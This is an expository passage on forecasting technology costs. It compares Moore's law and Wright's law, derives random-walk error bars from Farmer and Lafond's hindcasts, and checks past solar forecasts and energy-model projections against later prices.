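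Forecast errors varied far more between technologies than between formulas. The technology intercepts ranged from about −0.10 to 0.17 and the slopes from −0.018 to 0.015, roughly ten times the spread between formulas. At a ten-year horizon, the typical error rises from a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 between the lowest and highest formula intercepts, and from 1.3 to 2.3 between the lowest and highest technology intercepts. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Someone planning an investment therefore gains more from knowing how erratic the technology's costs have been than from choosing the best of these formulas.

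The solar forecast has a wide margin of error. Using Moore's law, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. These ranges show the typical error, so they are narrower than the 95% intervals forecasters often report.

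### Why a second variable made forecasts worse

Nagy and colleagues dropped the Nordhaus formula before the final comparison because, although it fitted past data well, it produced large and inconsistent errors on data it had not been fitted to. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a formula is flexible enough to fit random variation in the data as well as the trend.

Sahal's identity explains why this formula is so prone to the problem. If log cumulative production grows by *g* every year, time and production move in step, and the formula predicts a yearly change in log cost of *μ* − *bg*. The data can determine that total but not how to divide it. In the earlier example, where log cost falls by 0.10 a year and *g* is 0.30, these three versions fit the past equally well:

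| *μ* (effect of time) | *b* (effect of production) | Cost after ten years if *g* stays at 0.30 | Cost after ten years if *g* slows to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | 37% | 37% |
| 0 | 0.33 | 37% | 72% |
| +0.20 | 1 | 37% | 272% |

The third version describes a technology that would become more expensive every year if production did not offset the increase. A record of steady growth cannot rule this out. Real records contain small irregularities, and a least-squares fit gives whichever combination matches them best. The choice makes no difference while growth is steady, but a change in growth can then turn a forecast of falling costs into one of rising costs.

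The problem cannot be detected from how well a formula fits past data. Wright's law is the special case of the Nordhaus formula in which *μ* is zero, so with least squares the Nordhaus formula can always fit at least as well. The formula from Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen has a milder form of the same weakness, because annual and past production usually grow together. Nagy and colleagues blamed its extra parameter for its poor long-range forecasts.

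Researchers have often proposed adding research and development (R&D) spending to Wright's law, but companies rarely publish those figures, and a forecaster would have to predict future R&D as well as future production. An extra variable generally helps only if the data are rich enough to measure its effect and the forecaster can predict its future values, which is seldom the case with records of 10 or 20 years. Baumgärtner and Farmer reached a similar view about national energy costs. They fitted one simple model to all the countries, whereas earlier studies had fitted a separate model to each country's short record.

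### Alberth's test in doublings

In an earlier test with a much clearer result, *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve* (Alberth, 2008) found forecasts based on cumulative production "vastly superior" to those based on time.

A working-paper version, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, describes how Alberth tested Wright's law on 12 technologies, including the Ford Model T, computer memory, solar modules, nuclear plants and Brazilian ethanol. Alberth fitted a line to the first two data points on a log-log chart, forecast the price after one to six further doublings of cumulative production, then added the next data point and repeated the process. This gave up to 130 forecasts for one doubling ahead.

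These forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low when measured in logarithms. They tended to underestimate the average price when converted to dollars, because equal errors in logarithms are unequal in dollars. If a forecast is $10 and the price is equally likely to turn out to be $5 or $20, the average outcome is $12.50. Alberth also tried giving more weight to recent data, which reduced the average bias but generally spread the errors more widely.

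Forecasts of cost were much better than forecasts of the investment needed to make a technology competitive. For efficient gas-fired power plants, Alberth's cost forecasts two doublings ahead missed by less than 20%, but forecasts of the extra money buyers would have to spend before costs reached their 1997 level were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten or more. For Brazilian ethanol, buyers had already spent about 70% of this extra money before the forecast came within a factor of ten. A technology that costs twice as much as its rival must reach about nine times its current cumulative production to catch up at a learning rate of 20%, but about 96 times at 10%.

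Alberth measured how far ahead each forecast looked in doublings of cumulative production rather than in years, which probably explains much of the difference from the 2013 result. This puts a time trend at a disadvantage when growth slows and costs depend on production. In the earlier example, the log of cumulative production grows by 0.30 a year, so three doublings take seven years, and both laws predict that the cost will halve. If growth slows to 0.10, the same three doublings take 21 years. Wright's law still predicts a halving, but Moore's law predicts a fall of seven-eighths. If the cost does halve, the Moore's law forecast is too low by a factor of four.

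The choice of technologies also affects the result. Alberth selected products that were still growing, generally with enough data to forecast at least three doublings ahead, and acknowledged that all had achieved some success. With only 12 technologies, a few whose growth changed sharply could determine which formula did best. At six doublings only four remained: solar modules, computer memory, laser diodes and one type of gas turbine. The 2013 comparison covered five times as many technologies, so its finding that the formulas performed almost equally well is a better guide to a typical record. Alberth's finding may be more relevant when growth is changing, but a dozen successful technologies are weak evidence for a general rule.

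Lafond and colleagues compared Moore's law and Wright's law on 51 technologies and again found little difference. They used six years of data for each forecast and looked up to 20 years ahead. When Moore's law overestimated a cost, Wright's law usually did too, by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, mainly at the longest horizons, for which there were few forecasts.

### Forecasting production first

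The small advantage of Wright's law over Moore's law is less impressive than it looks, because Wright's law was tested with extra information. Lafond and colleagues based its forecasts on the cumulative production that each technology later reached, which no forecaster would have known at the time. Their Moore's law forecasts used only the date. Alberth's forecasts also took future production as given.

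Outside a hindcast, anyone using Wright's law to predict the cost in a particular year must first predict production, and errors in that prediction carry over to the cost. With an exponent of −0.33, the predicted cost falls by 21% if production is twice the expected amount, and by 54% if it is ten times that amount. Some early forecasts of solar prices were wrong partly because forecasters assumed that recent growth, sometimes as high as 50% a year, would continue, according to Alberth's working paper.

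A forecaster can avoid the problem by assuming that production will keep growing at its past rate, but Wright's law then gives almost the same forecast as Moore's law. Lafond and colleagues made this assumption for solar modules and obtained a decline in log price of 0.1209 a year from Wright's law and 0.1213 from Moore's. They recommend Moore's law for business-as-usual forecasts because it is simpler and nearly as accurate.

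Wright's law is more useful than Moore's law to a government deciding how many solar panels to subsidise. The government can influence production, and it needs to estimate how much cheaper panels would become if it subsidised more of them. Moore's law cannot be used for this because it relates cost only to time. Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production, but it can be used for this estimate only if the extra production would actually cause costs to fall.

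## Calculating how wrong a forecast is likely to be

Nagy and colleagues gave their solar forecasts an error range, using a formula they chose because it fit past errors. Farmer and Lafond instead started from a simple model of how costs change from year to year. They calculated how large forecast errors should be if the model is right, then compared the result with the errors of thousands of hindcasts.

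### Why a regression line gives narrow error bars

Fitting a least-squares line to the logarithm of cost usually means assuming that each year's deviation from the line is independent of the others. If a shortage pushes the cost 20% above the line this year, the regression model still predicts a cost near the line next year. Under this assumption, a forecast for 20 years ahead appears almost as accurate as one for next year, because the error in each comes only from a single year's deviation and a small error in the position of the line.

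Real costs often do not return to the line. A manufacturer that finds a cheaper process keeps using it, and later improvements start from the new, lower cost. Farmer and Lafond therefore use a random walk with drift, in which each year's cost starts from the previous year's:

log *p*ₜ = log *p*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

The drift *μ* is the average yearly change in log cost, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with an average of zero. The standard deviation of the shocks, *K*, is the technology's yearly volatility. The logarithms are natural, so a shock of 0.24 raises the cost by 27% and a shock of −0.24 lowers it by 21%. After *τ* years, the log cost has changed by *μτ* plus the sum of *τ* shocks. Some of the shocks cancel out, but nothing in the model pulls the cost back to an old trend.

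The two models can give similar trends but different uncertainty. A textbook chapter, *Stochastic and deterministic trends*, fits both to yearly visitor numbers. Both estimate growth of about 0.17 million people a year, but the range of likely outcomes is much wider in the model where shocks accumulate. More generally, Chatfield (1998) writes in *Prediction Intervals* that error bars tend to be too narrow because models often predict new data less accurately than their fit to old data suggests.

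### Deriving the error formula

Suppose a forecaster has *m* past yearly changes in log cost, which requires *m* + 1 years of data. The estimated drift is their average. When the changes are added up, all the values in the middle cancel, leaving

estimated *μ* = (last log cost − first log cost) / *m*

The forecast for *τ* years ahead is the last log cost plus *τ* times the estimated drift. Subtracting this from the actual outcome leaves two sources of error:

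error = *τ* × (true *μ* − estimated *μ*) + sum of *τ* future shocks

The variance, or average squared size, of this error follows in three steps.

1. Each future shock has variance *K*². If the shocks are independent, their variances add up to *K*²*τ*.
2. The estimated drift is the average of *m* changes that each have variance *K*², so its own variance is *K*²/*m*. The forecaster multiplies the drift by *τ*, which multiplies the variance by *τ*² and gives *K*²*τ*²/*m*.
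3. Past shocks cause the error in the drift, and future shocks cause the rest. Since past and future shocks are independent, the two variances add:

variance of the error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon in years equals the number of past annual changes in the data. Future shocks cause most of the uncertainty at shorter horizons. At longer horizons, most of it comes from error in the estimated drift, and the typical forecast error then grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

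This is a standard result, which the textbook chapter *Prediction intervals* gives in the equivalent form *σ*√(*h*(1 + *h*/*T*)), but forecasting software does not always apply it. R Documentation's *rwf {forecast}* explains that the `rwf` function in the R programming language allows for uncertainty in the drift, whereas fitting the same model through R's general time-series method does not.

The forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same few changes. With five changes, the estimate can easily be as low as a third of the true value or as high as 1.7 times it. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by replacing the normal distribution with Student's *t* distribution, which assigns a higher probability to large errors when data are scarce. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the forecast under the normal distribution, compared with 2.03 under Student's *t* with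 37 past changes and 2.78 with five.

### Transistors ten years ahead

Farmer and Lafond's transistor series has 38 yearly values, a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. Over ten years the expected change in log cost is −5.0, so the median forecast is that the cost will fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

If the forecast uses all 37 past changes and the shocks are independent, the variance is 0.24² × (10 + 100/37), or 0.73, so the standard deviation is 0.86. Multiplying this by 2.03 gives a margin of 1.73 in log cost, or a factor of nearly 6 in either direction. The 95% range runs from a 26-fold to an 840-fold fall in cost.

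A forecaster who had only five past changes, with the same estimated drift and volatility, would get a variance of 0.24² × (10 + 20), or 1.73. The 95% range would run from a 4-fold fall to a 5,700-fold fall, a factor of about 38 either side of the central forecast. If the forecaster ignored the uncertainty in the drift, the factor would be only about 8.

The next table compares these error bars with those from a regression line, assuming that transistor costs follow this random walk. The yearly costs in a 38-year record would then typically lie about 0.39 from the fitted line in log terms, and the usual regression formula would give the ranges in the middle column.

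| Years ahead | 95% range from a regression line | 95% range from the random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 1.6 |
| 5 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 3.2 |
| 10 | factor of 2.4 | factor of 5.7 |
| 20 | factor of 2.5 | factor of 15 |

The regression range is wider than necessary for a forecast one year ahead, because the method doesn't account for how far the latest cost is from the regression line. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the range is far too narrow.

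All these ranges surround the median. Farmer and Lafond avoid forecasting the mean because a small chance of very high costs can dominate it. When the drift is uncertain, the mean forecast eventually rises as the horizon lengthens, even for a technology that is very likely to get cheaper.

### Testing the formula with 8,212 hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the 53 technologies that had passed their filter for improvement. For every year with at least five past changes in cost, they estimated the drift and volatility from the latest five and forecast the cost in each later year of the record. This procedure allows 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for no more than 20 years ahead. They used such a short window to get as many tests as possible, and did not recommend it for real forecasts.

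To combine the results, they divided each error by the size the formula predicted for it. For a forecast based on five past changes, the typical ten-year error should be 5.5 times the yearly volatility. That is a miss of about 12% for American milk, whose volatility is 0.02, but a factor of 3.7 for transistors. After the division, each of these misses equals 1. If the model is right, the divided errors should all follow the same distribution, whether the forecast is for milk or transistors, one year ahead or 20.

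Farmer and Lafond used simulation to judge the results because overlapping forecasts are not independent tests. They generated artificial cost records with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, made the same forecasts from them, and repeated this many times. This showed how much the results could vary by chance if the model were true.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the predicted rate. But the average squared error was about twice what the formula implied, and the simulations ruled out chance as the explanation.

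### Correcting for shocks that continue

The formula assumes that one year's shock reveals nothing about the next, but in most of the records a bad year was more likely to follow another bad year, a pattern that yearly averages can produce by themselves. Farmer and Lafond added a term that carries part of each shock into the following year:

change in log cost = *μ* + *v*ₜ + *θv*ₜ₋₁

Here *v*ₜ is the new shock and *θ* is the share of last year's shock that carries over into this year. When *θ* is positive, the shocks partly reinforce one another, which widens the error bars. For long records and long horizons, the variance is multiplied by roughly (1 + *θ*)²/(1 + *θ*²).

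The records were too short to estimate *θ* reliably for each technology, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all of them and estimated it in two ways. Averaging the values measured in individual series gave 0.25, which increases the variance by about half. Choosing the value that best matched the size of the actual forecast errors gave 0.63, which nearly doubles it. With 0.63, the normalised errors fell close to a single Student's *t* distribution, and between 16% and 21% of simulated datasets fitted that distribution less well than the real data did, depending on the measure of fit. With 0.25, only about 1% or less of simulated datasets fitted less well.

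This is good evidence, but part of the agreement was almost guaranteed because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to make the average error come out right. The stronger evidence is that the same value also matched the errors at 20 different horizons and the shape of their distribution. The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 is unexplained. The larger value may be needed because the model leaves something out, such as a drift that changes over time. Farmer and Lafond say that the series are too short to establish whether the model is correctly specified. The larger value is still the better choice for error bars because it reflects how wrong forecasts have been in practice.

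For transistors, with 37 past changes, allowing for correlation between shocks widens the ten-year range from a factor of nearly 6 to about 10. The correlation matters even more for unlikely outcomes, such as solar modules costing more in 2030 than in 2013, to which Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% probability. They used a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and 33 past changes. Over 17 years, the median forecast is a fall of 1.7 in log price, with a standard deviation of 1.03. For the price to rise, it would have to end up at least 1.65 standard deviations above the median forecast, which has a probability of 5%. If the shocks were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.76 and the probability about 1%.

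The same calculation can give the probability that one technology will become cheaper than another. In Farmer and Lafond's example, the rival costs a third as much as solar modules in 2013, and its cost has no trend. If solar's drift is −0.10, solar has an even chance of being cheaper after 11 years. After 20 years, the probability is about 78% if the rival's cost stays fixed, but 71% if it is as volatile as solar's. These figures assume that the two costs fluctuate independently, which is doubtful if both depend on the same materials or interest rates.

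When Farmer and Lafond accounted for the correlation between shocks, the squared errors of their central forecasts fell by only a few percent. Using more past data helped much more. As they increased the window from four past changes to 16, the errors shrank roughly as the formula predicts for a constant drift. If drifts had changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse. Fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough for larger windows.

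The hindcasts also showed some bias, with costs at long horizons tending to fall slightly less than forecast. The bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that the evidence came from fewer and fewer technologies.

### Faster progress is more volatile

Technologies that improved faster also had more erratic costs. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the relationship:

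*K* = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in log cost)

The line relating volatility to the rate of cost decline accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility between technologies. It gives a volatility of 0.058 for a technology whose log cost falls by 0.05 a year, and 0.40 for one whose log cost falls by 0.50 a year. With 37 past changes and independent shocks, the slower technology's median cost after ten years is 61% of today's, with a 95% range of a factor of 1.5 either way. The faster technology's median cost falls 148-fold, with a 95% range of a factor of 18 either way. A forecaster can therefore be far more confident that the faster technology will become much cheaper than about the size of the fall.

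Transistors, with a volatility of 0.24, were unusually steady for their speed. DNA sequencing, which improved fastest of all, had a volatility of 0.83.

Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect that faster-improving technologies would be more volatile. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations. Their selection of data probably contributes too, because the filter removed technologies that improved slowly and erratically, such as Brazilian ethanol, whose volatility was 0.22 for a yearly fall of only 0.05. The filter cannot explain why fast technologies are volatile, since it would have kept a fast and steady one. The straight line depends heavily on five technologies: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. None of the other 48 improved by more than about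 0.12 a year. A fit on logarithmic scales, which gives these five less influence, still accounts for 73% of the variation.

### Error bars for Wright's law

Lafond and colleagues extended the method to forecasts based on cumulative production. They rewrote Wright's law in terms of yearly changes:

change in log cost = −*b* × (change in log cumulative production) + shock

As in the random walk, the shocks accumulate. The forecaster estimates *b* from past changes and takes future production as known. The variance of the error is then

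*σ*²(*τ* + *F*²/*S*)

Here *σ* is the volatility of the shocks, *F* is the total growth in log cumulative production over the forecast period, and *S* is the sum of its squared past yearly growth rates. The first term again comes from future shocks, and the second from errors in estimating *b*.

If log cumulative production always grows by the same amount *r* each year, then *F* = *τr* and *S* = *mr*². The growth rate cancels, the second term becomes *τ*²/*m*, and the formula is the same as for Moore's law. Steady growth therefore removes any advantage Wright's law might have had over Moore's law. To measure how strongly cost responds to production, a forecaster needs years in which production grew by different amounts.

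For solar modules, log cumulative production grew by an average of 0.318 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.133. If growth continues at the average rate, these fluctuations shrink the second term by about 15%. But with 40 past changes that term is already small, so the typical ten-year error falls by less than 2%. Production of Danish wind turbines was much more erratic, so the second term shrinks by almost half.

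Cumulative production grows more steadily for most products than it did for the wind turbines, because adding up production over many years smooths out its fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this effect. The formula implies that if annual production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates about a fifth as much as that of annual production.

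The formula also shows how a change in growth affects the uncertainty. For a ten-year forecast based on five past changes, the two terms are 10 and 20 if production keeps growing at its old rate. If log cumulative production grows twice as fast, the second term rises to 80 and the typical error increases by 73%. A government that plans to speed up deployment should therefore expect the forecast to be both lower and less certain.

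When Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's law with Moore's law on 51 products, they divided both sets of errors by the volatility of each product's cost so that they could pool them. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, partly because accounting for production left most of the volatility unexplained. The remaining volatility was 0.145 for solar modules, compared with 0.153 under Moore's law, and 0.226 for transistors, compared with 0.240. For hard disks it was higher than under Moore's law, at 0.364 compared with 0.314. The growth in a product's cumulative production in a particular year thus did little to explain why its cost had changed more or less than usual.

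They also assumed that part of one year's shock carries over into the next, and set that share at an average value of 0.19. Actual errors were within the range that their simulations produced. They got an estimate of around 0.4 by matching the errors directly, but this estimate changed with the length of the data window and the maximum horizon, which they took as a sign that the model was not entirely right. The choice of share affects the error bars more than the choice of law does. On a log scale, using 0.63 instead of 0.19 widens a long-range forecast's error bars by about 18%, while using Moore's law instead of Wright's widens them by about 5% for solar modules.

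### What the method assumes

The method treats every technology as the same kind of random process, with its own drift and volatility but the same correlation between shocks. Farmer and Lafond call this a bold assumption and expect that the correlation varies between technologies. They accept it because estimating the correlation separately for each technology, from only 10 or 20 yearly values, would add more error than it removed. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) identifies overfitting of this kind as one reason energy forecasts have been unreliable.

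Most of the records are also too short to test directly whether shocks last, since the tests that distinguish a random walk from a steady trend with temporary disturbances need much longer series. The evidence for the random walk is indirect. It forecast better than the alternatives Farmer and Lafond tried, particularly a few years ahead, and its errors grew as expected.

The calculation also assumes that structural breaks will be no larger or more frequent than those in the sample. The value of 0.63 partly reflects past breaks, so the error bars allow to some extent for an ordinary change of trend, but not for a kind of break that the sample lacks. Because all 53 technologies became cheaper over the full period of their records, the error bars probably understate the risk that a technology will stop improving altogether.

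Evidence about long horizons is especially limited. Of the 8,212 possible forecasts, 1,821 extend more than 20 years ahead, all from the six series with more than 26 yearly values: milk, magnesium, aluminium, transistors, memory chips and solar modules. Milk accounts for 1,431 of these, including every forecast beyond 34 years. Farmer and Lafond found that including the longer horizons did not significantly change their results, but this mostly confirms that the method works for milk, one of the steadiest series in the database. In November 2026, Baumgärtner and Farmer used the same method to calculate the error bars on their solar and wind forecasts, which extend to 2050.

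## How the forecasts have fared against outcomes and experts

In a hindcast, the researcher already knows the outcomes when choosing the method. Forecasts published in advance are a harder test, and two for solar power are now old enough to compare with later prices.

### Solar forecasts and later prices

Farmer and Lafond started their forecast from the 2013 module price of $0.82 a watt. The drift, volatility and other settings they published are enough to calculate a forecast range for any later year. The table compares three of these ranges with later prices, all in 2013 dollars per watt. The last column shows the percentage of the forecast distribution that lay below the actual price, so 50% would mean the price matched the median.

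| Year | Median forecast | 95% range | Actual price | Share of forecast below actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.45 | $0.16 to $1.27 | $0.34 | 31% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 | $0.23 | 36% |
| 2026 (November) | $0.22 | $0.04 to $1.21 | $0.08 | about 10% |

The 2019 price is from Our World in Data's series. The 2023 price is based on Baumgärtner and Farmer's figure of $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars. The 2026 price is the Chinese export price of $0.106, adjusted for roughly 40% inflation since 2013. Chinese modules are unusually cheap, at about a sixth of the price in protected markets such as Japan, so a worldwide average would be closer to the median.

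All three prices were inside the forecast range and below the median. These successes aren't independent, because a low price in 2019 made a low price in 2023 more likely. The ranges are also very wide. By 2026 the top is about 30 times the bottom, so only an extraordinary change would have put the price outside the range.

Farmer and Lafond's 5% probability that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 is harder to judge. The Chinese export price would have to rise more than tenfold in four years, after inflation, to reach that level. It almost certainly won't, but this is little evidence that 5% was the right figure, because a forecaster who had said 1% or 20% would also have expected the price to fall.

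In the second forecast, made with data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, within a range of 3 to 12 cents. NLR's *Residential PV*, a page from a US government laboratory, estimates that systems in a moderately sunny part of the country generate 17% of their maximum output, or about 1,490 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt. Suppose investors recover 8% of a system's cost each year and maintenance costs another 1%, which are Baumgärtner and Farmer's averages across countries for 2022. Electricity then costs 6 cents if the system costs about $1,000 per kilowatt, and 12 cents if it costs about $2,000. If investors recover only 5% a year, the system can cost about $3,000 per kilowatt before its electricity exceeds 12 cents. American home systems cost well over $2,000 per kilowatt in 2020, so their electricity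 was probably near or above the top of the range. The forecast would look better in Germany, where installation costs in the mid-2010s were about half the American level, according to Farmer and Lafond.

Nagy and colleagues estimated that electricity from industrial-scale solar systems typically cost about two-thirds as much as from home systems, so the costs of large plants cannot be compared directly with this forecast. Applying that ratio and interpolating between their forecasts for 2020 and 2030 gives about 2.3 cents for 2025, with a range of roughly 0.7 to 7.7 cents. The actual world average for large plants was 4.4 cents, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures reported by Balkan Green Energy News (2026). That is inside the range but nearly twice the central forecast, although inflation since 2009 explains part of the gap. Costs also vary by country. PV Tech's *IRENA: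 Global solar PV LCOE increases by 0.6% in 2024* gives 7 cents for the United States and 3.3 cents for China.

Modules therefore became cheaper than the central forecast, while solar electricity stayed more expensive. One reason is that modules are now a small part of the cost of a solar plant. In 2023 they cost about $260 per kilowatt, while the rest of the plant cost $300 to $900. Where the rest costs $600, even free modules would reduce the investment by only 30%. Even an accurate forecast of module prices is therefore not a reliable basis for forecasting electricity bills.

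Forecasts of how much solar power people would install have a more mixed record. Farmer and Lafond noted that a simple extension of past growth would take solar to 20% of energy consumption by 2027. That is almost certainly too high. Even if solar grew 30% a year and alone supplied all useful energy by 2036, the date Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate for solar and wind together, its share in 2027 would be no more than about 9%. On the other hand, Farmer and Lafond contrasted their extrapolation with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency (IEA), in which solar panels supplied only 16% of electricity in 2050.

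Recent prices do not show whether the trend has ended. The cost of electricity from large solar plants hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025* describes module prices as relatively stable from 2025 to early 2026, after falling dramatically since 2022. Given Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and volatility, module prices should stay flat or rise in about one year out of four.

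### Curves against expert judgement

The main alternative to extending a curve is expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a best guess and a range of likely costs. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such estimates with forecasts from four statistical models. Some models predicted costs from cumulative installed capacity, as in Wright's law, and others from time, as in Moore's law.

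They could make the comparison for six energy technologies that had both expert forecasts and later cost data. For each, they made model forecasts from various past years, then compared both the model and expert forecasts with the actual cost in 2019, at most ten years later. They judged each forecast by its median and by the range from its 5th to its 95th percentile, which should contain the outcome 90% of the time.

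Some of the experts' ranges contained the 2019 cost, but the models' ranges did so much more often. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, the research institute of one co-author, reports that the models' medians were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Some models did better than others.

The experts and the models mostly overestimated costs, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. This is plausible, since a model fitted to earlier data cannot account for a new subsidy programme. But these errors are no reason to lower every forecast, because in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, which covered many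 more industries, costs at long horizons tended to fall slightly less than predicted.

Experts underestimated the fall in solar power's cost, but they have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear costs that missed a rise and were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Overconfidence is a more consistent problem. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that retrospective reviews find outcomes too often outside the ranges that experts gave. In Meng and colleagues' 2030 forecasts for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

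The comparison was not entirely fair to the experts, who answered before 2019, while the researchers ran the models afterwards, with the outcomes available. The sample of six technologies is also very small. If the outcomes are independent, a method whose 90% ranges are accurate will capture all six 53% of the time, and one whose ranges really contain only 70% of outcomes will still do so 12% of the time. The costs of energy technologies tend to move together, so these six provide even less evidence than six independent outcomes would. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

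Experts are still necessary when a technology has too short a history for a learning curve, but it may be better to ask them about something other than cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024, in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation must be customised. The researchers then use the learning rates of past technologies with similar ratings. When they applied this method to concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs. But these are established technologies, and knowing how they turned out may have influenced the experts.

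### Energy-system models and the cost of solar

Governments often rely on integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together. The models calculate, for example, which power plants a country would build to meet a climate target at the lowest cost. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared past results from these models with the later cost of solar power.

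Nine modelling teams projected how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Across 2,905 of their projections, the average was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, a fall of 2.6% a year reduces the cost by 23%, 6% a year by 46%, and 15% a year by 80%. A solar system in 2020 therefore cost about a quarter of what the average projection implied.

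Many of these models already included Wright's law. Way and colleagues suggest that the errors came largely from limits that modellers had added to it. In these models, low costs lead to more construction, which lowers costs further. Many models also assume that investors can see the future perfectly, so without limits a model may project solar plants being built faster than anyone could build them in practice. To prevent this, modellers cap the speed of construction or set a floor below which the cost cannot fall. Actual solar costs repeatedly fell below these floors. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for such floors and use none in their own forecasts.

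The modellers call their results projections, not forecasts, because each one depends on assumptions about policy. This is a reasonable defence of any single scenario, but it does not explain why all 2,905 erred in the same direction. Way and colleagues also looked separately at the scenarios with the strictest climate policies and fastest technical progress, and even in these the projected costs were consistently too high. The models were more accurate for established technologies such as fossil fuels.

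Way and colleagues tested their version of Wright's law, which includes error bars, on past data for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen). Most of the later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the record was short and volatile, but their ranges were wide enough to allow for this. Comparing these hindcasts with energy models is biased towards Wright's law, because the hindcasts used the amount of each technology that people later installed, whereas the energy models relied on projections of it, which were usually too low. A forecast of 2020 solar costs published in 2010 is better evidence. It also used Wright's law, without error bars, and Way and colleagues found it far more accurate than the energy-model and IEA projections of the time.

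The newer projections are closer to the trend. In November 2026, Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 models in the database for the latest full report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). For each scenario, they calculated the cost their method would predict at the worldwide solar or wind capacity assumed for 2040, then compared it with the scenario's cost for the United States.

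About 85% of the solar scenarios had costs above Baumgärtner and Farmer's median. Only about 11% were below their 25th percentile, and none were below the 15th. The main reason was outdated starting costs. If a scenario starts with a cost 50% too high and then applies the right rate of decline, its cost will still be 50% too high in 2040. When Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected the starting costs, most scenarios agreed well with their median. Some scenarios were so out of date that they had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has.

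For wind, where Baumgärtner and Farmer expect a floor under costs, the scenarios agreed well with their median forecast without any correction, and 38% were above it. For both technologies, the scenarios covered a much narrower range of costs than the forecasts. Nobody yet knows what solar plants will cost in 2040, so the comparison can show that a scenario used old data but not which forecast is right.

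### Why the solar record is weak evidence for other technologies

Solar power is the best-known success of curve extrapolation, but it is an unrepresentative test of the method. Forecasters wrote about solar modules because their price had already fallen for decades. Way and colleagues chose their four main technologies partly for their strong, well-documented trends. They also note that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant, and that carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

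The tests on other technologies are less independent than the number of papers suggests. Way and colleagues, like Baumgärtner and Farmer, rely on the tests by Farmer and Lafond and by Lafond and colleagues, which used almost the same records. Farmer is an author of all four papers and of the 2013 comparison of formulas, and Way also worked on the comparison with experts. The results could all be correct, but a flaw in the shared data would affect them all.

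Choosing a method after the outcomes are known can also make hindcasts look too good. A researcher can try several data windows, ways of counting production and adjustments for correlated shocks, and keep those that work best. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, shows that equally defensible versions of the model gave very different forecasts, even with the same learning rate.

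Suppose the world has 10 gigawatts of electrolysers, including one gigawatt of a new type, and manufacturers then add 10 gigawatts of the new type. If each type benefits only from its own production, cumulative production of the new type rises elevenfold and, at a learning rate of 20%, its cost falls by 54%. If all types learn from one another, the relevant total only doubles and the cost falls by 20%. The new type has too little history to show which assumption is right, and a researcher who waits for the outcome can easily find reasons for the assumption that matched it.

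### What a fair prospective test would require

A fair test would cover technologies chosen by a fixed rule, such as every energy technology with at least ten years of cost data, so that it included technologies like nuclear power and carbon capture as well as those that are getting cheaper. Before the outcomes were known, the forecasters would have to publish their forecasts and code and specify the price series, unit and inflation index that would be used to judge the forecasts. The difficulty of comparing home solar systems with large plants shows why they would need to specify these measures.

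Forecasts based on Wright's law would also require forecasts of production. The researchers could score each cost forecast twice, once with predicted production and once with actual production, to separate errors about production from errors about its effect on cost. Experts and energy-system modellers would answer the same questions on the same date. The researchers would also compare all the forecasts with the assumption that costs will stay at that date's level, since a method that cannot beat this assumption is of little use.

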